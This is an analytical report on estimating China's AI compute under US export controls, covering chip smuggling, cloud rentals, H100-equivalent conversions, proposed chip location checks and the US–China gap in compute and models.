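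Nvidia's accounts recorded sales of its H20 chip until Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. After that, the best evidence of what replaced it was a *Financial Times* estimate of smuggling over the next three months. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington reversed the restriction in July, but Epoch AI says it is unclear whether demand recovered after Beijing kept the H20 out. Chinese import limits can therefore also leave chips unrecorded.

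American controls don't explain all the differences in the table. Huawei would probably be secretive even without them, and they have little to do with the difficulty of converting its chips to H100e.

### Chips designed around the limits

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia complied by slowing only the links between chips in the A800 and H800. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed threshold and tightened the one for arithmetic. Nvidia responded with the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast links and memory. The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of each chip.

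| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 624 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 900 |

The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and one of the thresholds in the 2023 rule was 2,400.

An H800 counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e), although its links to other chips are less than half as fast as an H100's. This count overstates its value for large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. There is no standard correction, because engineers can work around the slow links, as DeepSeek did by designing V3's training to send less data over them.

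The H20 is a bigger problem for the unit. The total for the 1.5 million sold in China depends on which column of the table one uses:

By arithmetic: 1,495,352 × (296 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 224,000 H100e

By memory bandwidth: 1,495,352 × (4.0 ÷ 3.35) ≈ 1.79 million H100e

Arithmetic is the better measure for training. A chip in training works on many tokens at once, so it does many calculations with each parameter it reads from memory. Bandwidth matters more when a finished model generates an answer, because the chip has to read the parameters again for every new token. If the parameters fill 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read them 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times. But operators usually use each reading to serve many users, so arithmetic matters too. For inference, 1.5 million H20s are therefore probably worth something between the two totals.

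The choice of measure also changes the total for China's legal chip imports. The A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s come to about 441,000 H100 equivalents when measured by arithmetic performance, and about 2.1 million when measured by bandwidth.

The limits for case-by-case review since January 2026 cover memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic, as Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* explains. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, with about 20,900 TPP (the limit is 21,000) and 6,000 gigabytes per second (the limit is 6,500). AMD was already selling the chip, so officials may have set the limits to fit it. A future chip designed for these limits should at least have a better balance of arithmetic and memory bandwidth than the H20.

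### Interested witnesses

Many of the people who know most about Chinese compute also want a particular policy. In 2026 Jensen Huang argued on a podcast that China already had enough compute to build frontier AI, which would mean that selling it more chips does little harm. Nvidia has sold chips in China for years, so he probably knows the market better than most outsiders. But he supported this by saying that China makes at least 60% of the world's "mainstream chips", and ChinaTalk points out that this figure seems to include chips for cars and washing machines.

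The same company could have reason to understate China's compute under one export rule and to overstate China's chip production under another. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP and wants tighter controls, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of American capacity. Under such a cap, exporters would gain from a low estimate of what China has. His later SCALE Act would instead allow exports of chips up to 110% as good as the best that China can make at scale, so exporters would gain from a high estimate of Huawei's production.

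Senator Tom Cotton called the Megaspeed case "just the tip of the iceberg", according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee and may have seen classified evidence, but he gave no figure that anyone could test. He also introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on chips' locations. The Commerce Department holds the files from its own Megaspeed inquiry, but it is defending its own conduct when it says it handled the inquiry "strictly by the book" (Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*).

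Statements against a speaker's interest, such as Huang's admission that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, deserve more weight. A less certain example is Nvidia's reported private remark that chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Congressman Bill Foster something like "yeah, of course we can do this". The remark would be strong evidence if Nvidia had put it in writing, but it did not, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill.

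Dealers inside China sell the restricted chips fairly openly because, according to Epoch AI, doing so is not illegal there. They have to advertise to find customers, which is why reporters could count them, but needing customers also gives them a reason to exaggerate their stock.

### Records that the controls create

Exporters must state in their license applications to BIS which chips they want to sell, how many and to whom. The law normally keeps these applications confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the same law to publish the applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast wants tighter controls,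 but he released the documents themselves, so outsiders can check the committee's summary.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. Tencent's figure is well above the limit of 100,000 H200s per company given in earlier Chinese reporting. Either the earlier reporting was wrong, or the limit did not apply to AMD chips or to a company's subsidiaries.

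Export approvals are poor evidence that chips were delivered. The entries in the U.S. records are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold at most about 126,000 H200s in China in the two quarters to October 2026, or 14% of the roughly 879,000 chips approved. The 3.4 million chips requested are an even worse guide to deliveries, because an exporter who expects BIS to refuse part of a request has a reason to ask for more. The records do make the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong a little more believable, since BIS had approved enough chips to cover both those and the ones sold.

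Applicants must also give BIS a list of any remote cloud users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Outside estimators have no comparable data. But the list covers only the customers of data centres that receive licensed chips, and few of those chips have arrived so far.

Company write-downs are public, so they can help show how much trade an export control stopped. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer expected to sell. If each chip cost Nvidia about $6,000, half its selling price, the charge would cover at most 750,000 H20s. The true number is probably lower, because the charge also covers parts on order that never became chips. The write-down is therefore good evidence that the control stopped a large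 amount of trade, but it gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips.

An indictment becomes public once a court unseals it, but that can take years. Commerce Department investigators reportedly began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the first charges to mention the company came in December 2026. BIS had also put a hold on shipments to the alleged front company in the Supermicro case long before the public heard of it. An estimate for 2026 that relies on court files will miss cases that officials already know about.

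US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought were likely to go to China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Outsiders normally learn the results only if a case reaches court. Even a complete set of results would overstate the overall rate of smuggling, because officials chose shipments they already suspected.

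### Identifying cloud customers

The government could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report the Chinese ones. This would most improve estimates of rented chips, which add more uncertainty to ChinaTalk's total than any other channel. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs this information even if it never blocks a rental.

The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024, but ChinaTalk was still asking the Commerce Department to implement it in April 2026. The January 2026 policy requires Chinese buyers of licensed chips to screen their remote users, and the November rule adds some reporting. Neither covers data centres in the United States, though the pending Remote Access Security Act could. In June, Moolenaar and Congressman Josh Gottheimer introduced a weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report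 suspected misuse (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)). These reports might lead to prosecutions but could not be used to calculate a total.

Tan expects most of the cost to fall on cloud companies, and cites government audits that found BIS already struggling to enforce its rules on hardware. Customers can use shell companies, split their work among providers, and disguise their location. Foreign governments may also object to American checks on data centres in their countries. These problems are more serious for enforcement than for measurement. If the largest providers reported their Chinese customers accurately, the range for rentals would probably narrow considerably, even if some small customers escaped detection.

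### Checking where chips are

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A server at a known place contacts the chip, which replies with an authenticated identity, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

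A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. A smuggler can't speed up a reply, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that slowing it would give a suspiciously wide range of possible locations.

The share of chips that stop responding to the checks would be the most useful result for estimators. It could replace some of the guesswork in Epoch AI's detection rate. Some unresponsive chips would be switched off or deliberately kept offline, so the share would be closer to an upper limit on smuggling than an estimate of it. The checks would reveal little about chips already in China and nothing about rentals, since a chip in Malaysia responds the same way whoever is using it.

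The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes the act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the bill (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

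The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require some form of check on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic inspections would be enough to comply, and that an owner with advance notice could move chips before the inspectors arrived. If Commerce chose periodic inspections, the act might add little to what outsiders or officials know.

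Cost estimates for location verification depend on what the system includes. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put a software-only system at less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, projects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" for a system that also includes physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET's estimate is probably the better guide for a system meant to support enforcement. The CSET report supports using location checks to generate leads, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Outside researchers would still need that body or BIS to publish totals.

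Nvidia says it wants no "backdoors", "kill switches" or "spyware" in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch. That answers only part of the objection, because any new way to contact a chip could have its own security flaws. Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this risk and favours closer checks on customers and resellers. Those checks would also help with rentals, but they would not show whether a chip had moved after its sale.

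### Paying informants

Employees of a smuggling company may know exactly how many chips it moved. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. AIAIAI.FYI does not list it among the three chip bills in the December defence text.

The fines would cover the rewards, so the main public cost would be the staff who check the tips. But rewards also attract false or exaggerated reports, and BIS has few people to sort through them. Informants in China could face serious risks, so tips from there would probably be rarer than tips from Singapore or the United States.

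A good informant could settle a disputed number, such as how many of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Tips would be less helpful for estimating all smuggling, because people would report the schemes likely to bring the largest fines. A sudden increase in known cases after the rewards began could reflect more reporting rather than more smuggling.

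## What the estimates say about the US–China balance

At the end of 2025 China had between 6% and 14% of the world's AI compute, depending on which chips count as China's. The first row of the table covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought legally. Each of the other rows adds ChinaTalk's median estimate for one of the remaining channels. The shares are percentages of Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million H100e. The last column compares China with the roughly 15.5 million H100e that the five US hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI owned.

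| Chips counted as Chinese | H100e | Share of world total | US owners' compute ÷ China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | 1.16 million | 5.8% | 13 |
| Adding smaller Chinese designers | 1.37 million | 6.8% | 11 |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Adding chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14.2% | 5 |

(The last ratio assumes that the same US companies own all the rented chips, so it subtracts them from the US total.)

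The 14% figure is the best guide to what Chinese developers could use at the time, and the 9% figure is the best guide to what they would keep if the United States ended all rentals. Both are uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the full total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, gives a share of 9% to 24%.

### What the world total includes

Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It already includes smuggled and rented chips, because Nvidia sold them, so assigning them to China raises China's count but not the world total. It excludes chips from smaller Chinese designers, but adding their 203,000 H100e to the world total would lower each share by no more than 0.1 percentage points. It also excludes Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, which are few compared with Google's and Amazon's.

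Confusing chips sold with chips running causes a much larger error. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025. Dividing China's 2.85 million by 12 million gives 24%, but some of China's chips were also waiting to be installed, so its share of running compute was probably lower.

The two countries look much closer when compared by data-centre power capacity. Everlyn and colleagues put US capacity at 56 GW for the end of 2026 and China's at over 24 GW, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. These totals include ordinary data centres, and many Chinese AI chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest. Power is therefore a poor measure of the gap in AI compute, though it is relevant to how many more chips China could run.

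### New chips in 2026

China's share of new production is smaller than its share of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would then be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei's is at the high end of its interval and Nvidia's at the low end.

Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 production is larger than its total for all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, partly because it converts the two to H100e differently. The production study converts chips by TPP, which counts the fast 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newest chips, while the world total uses 8-bit speed. If all 5.9 million of Nvidia's 2026 chips were B300s, they would come to about 14.9 million H100e by 8-bit speed, and Huawei's output would be 6% of that. The real percentage would be lower because some of the chips are from Nvidia's faster Rubin generation.

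The comparison also covers only one company on each side. It leaves out Google's TPUs, which added about a third as much compute as Nvidia's chips in the last quarter of 2025, and Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Including both would probably widen the gap.

Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic performance. Counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be about 0.5% of Nvidia's by arithmetic performance and 1.4% by bandwidth. For 2028, the estimates are about 1% and 3.2%.

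### The largest developers

OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than Chinese companies had bought legally and almost as much as all the AI chips in China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. This estimate fits the 1.82 million in the third row of the table, but not the 2.85 million that includes rented chips.

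ByteDance is probably the largest user of AI compute in China. Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026) reports that ByteDance has bought more GPUs than any other Chinese company, but nobody has published a reliable count. 凤凰网 identifies ByteDance as the company that leases about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. That would be almost 5 GW, or two and a half times OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. But the capacity also supports ByteDance's video apps and cloud business, and much of it may hold ordinary servers, so ByteDance doesn't necessarily have more AI compute than OpenAI.

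ByteDance's budget is also uncertain. In May 2026, two people put its planned capital spending at about $30 billion, but Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that month that the company was discussing as much as $70 billion. If ByteDance spent half of $70 billion on chips at the H200's 2025 price, it would get about 1.35 million H100e, far more than it could have obtained inside China.

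The gap looks wider for China's specialist AI developers. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. If OpenAI is the comparison, a Chinese laboratory would have 17,000 to 174,000 H100e. Zhipu's accounts imply about 18,000 for research, and SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek in early 2025 comes to about 24,500, both near the bottom of that range.

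### What exports would change

Export controls account for some of this gap, but estimating how much requires guessing what China would have bought without them. The most detailed attempt is *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP published it the day before President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. The paper estimates how much more of the compute produced in 2026 would go to the United States than to China.

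| Scenario | US lead, 8-bit work | US lead, 4-bit work |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The lead is larger for 4-bit work because the United States would have most of the Blackwell chips, while the H200 runs no faster with 4-bit numbers. The ranges for unlimited exports depend mainly on Chinese demand. IFP assumes that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies and that smugglers would still bring in some Blackwells. In some scenarios, making H200s for China also leaves Nvidia with less memory and packaging for US customers' chips. IFP's summary gives the bottom of the range as 1.2, slightly below any figure in its main text.

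Epoch's later production estimates allow a rough check. The table divides Nvidia's 14.9 million H100e by different amounts of Chinese supply, counting each licensed chip as one H100e.

| Chinese supply in 2026 | H100e | Nvidia's output ÷ Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 17 |
| Adding smuggling at Epoch's 2025 rate | 1.36 million | 11 |
| Adding the 879,000 chips that BIS approved | 2.24 million | 6.7 |
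| Adding instead the 3.4 million chips that exporters requested | 4.76 million | 3.1 |

The first row is fairly close to IFP's 21, and the last is within its range for unlimited exports, so IFP's scenarios were reasonable estimates of how much difference large exports could make. But IFP was wrong about demand, as it expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers and noted that Beijing had not restricted them. Beijing then restricted them, which limited legal H200 supply in 2026 more than US licensing did.

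IFP also assumes that exported chips would add to China's supply rather than replace Chinese chips. This is probably right for 2026. Shortages of HBM keep Huawei's production below demand, so Huawei would probably still sell all its Ascend chips if China imported H200s. But legal imports could replace smuggled or rented chips. Grey-market demand seems to have fallen when the US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, and a company that could buy H200s at home would have less need to rent compute in a Malaysian data centre. Each exported chip would therefore probably add less than one chip to the compute that Chinese developers can use.

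Money would limit China's compute even without controls. In testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chan named weaker access to capital, along with the controls, as a reason for Chinese companies' compute shortage. ByteDance's $30 billion budget has to cover buildings, memory and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute alone. The funding gap is consistent with IFP's result that the United States would stay ahead in every scenario, although a lead of 1.2 or 1.3 to 1 would be small.

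### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

Opponents argue that the export controls create a protected market for Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* presents them as a catalyst for China's chip industry. Some evidence supports this view. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new AI computing power in China, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's exports. Feng reports that ByteDance is giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly to reduce geopolitical risk and partly because Beijing wants it to.

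Epoch AI's production study describes how this could improve Huawei's products. Developers that can't get enough Nvidia chips move work to Ascends and find faults in the software. Huawei fixes the faults, which makes the chips more useful and attracts more work. Nvidia's software improved in a similar way. Epoch thinks this process has barely begun. Its *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia while exploring alternatives.

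IFP replies that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States sold. Beijing's response to the H200 supports this, since it turned away a better chip to protect demand for Chinese ones. Huawei also launched the Ascend line in 2018, four years before the first controls on AI chips. And extra demand can't raise Chinese chip output much while HBM is scarce, and the controls worsen that shortage.

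The argument is stronger for the years after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Suppose that the controls reduce China's supply by 1 million H100e a year from 2026 to 2028, and that a quarter of Huawei's 12 million in 2030 exists only because of the controls. China would then recover the full 3 million in one year, but several years late, when those chips would be a much smaller share of the world's compute. Epoch expects Nvidia's output alone to approach 100 million H100e a year by 2028. No one has measured what fraction of Huawei's growth the controls caused, so the argument still rests on a judgement about when compute will matter most.

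### Can more chips make up for weaker ones?

Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for its weaker chips by using more of them. He said on the podcast covered by ChinaTalk that AI is a parallel computing problem, and that China could therefore put "4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free".

The biggest problem with this is the number of chips. A B300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 8-bit operations, so matching 5.9 million B300s would take almost 30 million Ascends, roughly 20 times what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. China does seem to have the electricity. According to 凤凰网, it has another 20 GW of data centres under construction, which could power 14 million Ascends at about 1.4 kW per chip. At the rate expected for 2026, Huawei would need more than nine years to make that many.

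Huang's argument is more plausible for a single developer. ChinaTalk disagrees, and compares two hypothetical countries that each have 2 million H100e of compute. One has 1.55 million mostly strong chips, and the other has 7 million mostly weak ones. ChinaTalk predicts that the second country would fall behind because its chips lack 4-bit arithmetic and have slower memory and networks.

The point about memory is weaker than it looks, because a large stock of slower chips can have plenty of memory bandwidth in total. A B200 has 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and Huawei's 910C has only 3.2, but matching the B200's arithmetic performance would take about three 910Cs, which together have 9.6. Huawei's 950PR, which uses cheaper memory, has about as much bandwidth as the B200 for the same arithmetic performance.

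Networking is a more serious obstacle. Eight B200s can read from their own memory at a combined 64 terabytes per second but exchange data with each other at only 14.4. Spreading a model over more chips sends more of its data over the slower links. Huawei's current system lets 384 chips communicate at full speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks. Huawei plans to link 8,192, but at that size distant chips will share connections that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but warns that the company has not published the measurements needed to judge them.

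Software may be just as important. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Chinese chips are also hard to pool. Blablová and Rahman point out that the supply is split among many developers and that chips from different designers use different software and number formats.

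Later evidence is more favourable to Huang. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan announced it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) says the claim looks technically feasible. The model activates only about 48 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times as many as DeepSeek's V3 took. Cunningham estimates the run took about 33 days. Meituan said the chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910Bs or something similar.

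LongCat shows that large training runs are possible on networks of weaker chips. Meituan didn't publish how long the run took or how much of the chips' speed it used, so the run doesn't show whether such training is efficient. The model also performs worse than the leading ones.

Cunningham's estimates of how many Ascend chips would replace one Nvidia GB300 are probably the best summary of the hardware gap, though they come from a model rather than direct tests.

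| Measure | Ascends per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Arithmetic on paper, and inference in practice | 3 to 5 |
| Training of the most advanced models in practice | 8 to 10 |

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gave a similar ratio in a leaked talk to investors, saying that the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this reasonable for inference but too generous for training. In H100e terms, about five of Huawei's latest chips equal one GB300, so the measure overstates their value for training by a factor of up to two.

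### From compute to models

If compute alone decided how good a model is, Chinese models would be years behind. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer with a fraction of a rival's compute is behind by:

lag in months = 12 × ln(rival's compute ÷ own compute) ÷ ln(4)

By the formula, a tenfold compute gap gives a lag of about 20 months, and a hundredfold gap about 40. Published estimates of the lag between models are much shorter. Shen, in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, reports a June 2026 estimate that China was "100 days behind" in the capabilities of its best models. A lag of 100 days corresponds to a compute gap of less than 1.5 to 1.

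The lag is hard to measure. Estimates in days or months depend on the tests used, and they normally compare released models, so they are too short if US developers keep their best models private for longer than Chinese developers do. Developers' choices also affect scores. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and in early December it led open-weight models (those anyone can download) on the Progress Index from the tester Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But it scored 81% on a hacking test where it could have scored 90.5%, because Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Anyone judging the lag by that test would mistake a safety decision for a lack of compute or skill.

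Even so, the lag is clearly much shorter than the compute gap would suggest. One reason is that the final training run needs only a small part of a large developer's compute. Cunningham estimates that the original Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, that is about 20 million H100e-hours:

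- 20,000 H100e would take about 41 days.
- OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100e, could in principle do the same amount of work in a day.

The 870,000 figure is based on the assumption that OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and inference, as Epoch AI estimates it did over 2025. Cunningham suggests that the final training run may use a fifth or less of all the compute that goes into developing a model. A developer with far less compute can therefore still train a strong model, but it can try fewer ideas first.

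A shortage of compute also limits how many people a developer can serve, as when Moonshot stopped taking subscribers for K3. Developers can reach more people by publishing their models, because users can then run them on their own chips or through another company. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models that other developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models can therefore spread much further than Chinese compute alone would allow.

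More efficient algorithms are another common explanation. Chan notes that Chinese companies rely heavily on models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, and that DeepSeek devised a way to process long texts with less compute. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that efficiency closes a gap only if it helps the side with less compute more than it helps the other side. If both sides use the same technique, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Most Chinese laboratories publish their methods, so American laboratories can apply them with more chips.

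Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one, favours the developer that is behind. It lets a Chinese laboratory benefit from compute that OpenAI or Anthropic has already used. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Zhipu, who said that the company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had fallen behind schedule, partly because US developers had become better at blocking distillation. The new limits on renting chips could delay the model until 2027. If distillation explains much of the short lag, the lag could grow even if China's compute does not fall.

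The same article reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign compute. If development time depended only on compute, that would mean at least half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. The effect on the lag would be smaller than the doubling suggests. Suppose each new model is three months behind the best American one when it comes out, and the American models improve steadily:

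| Time between releases | Lag at release | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months |

The average lag would grow by three months, or more if each model were also further behind at release. Ahmed (2026) similarly warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

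Moonshot's expectation comes from unnamed people. A complete loss of access is the worst case, since the November rule still allows small rentals and licensed ones. Smaller updates between major releases, such as K3.1 Pro, would also shorten the lag. K3.1 Pro came out four weeks before the rule took effect, so its results don't show how well Moonshot can manage without foreign chips.
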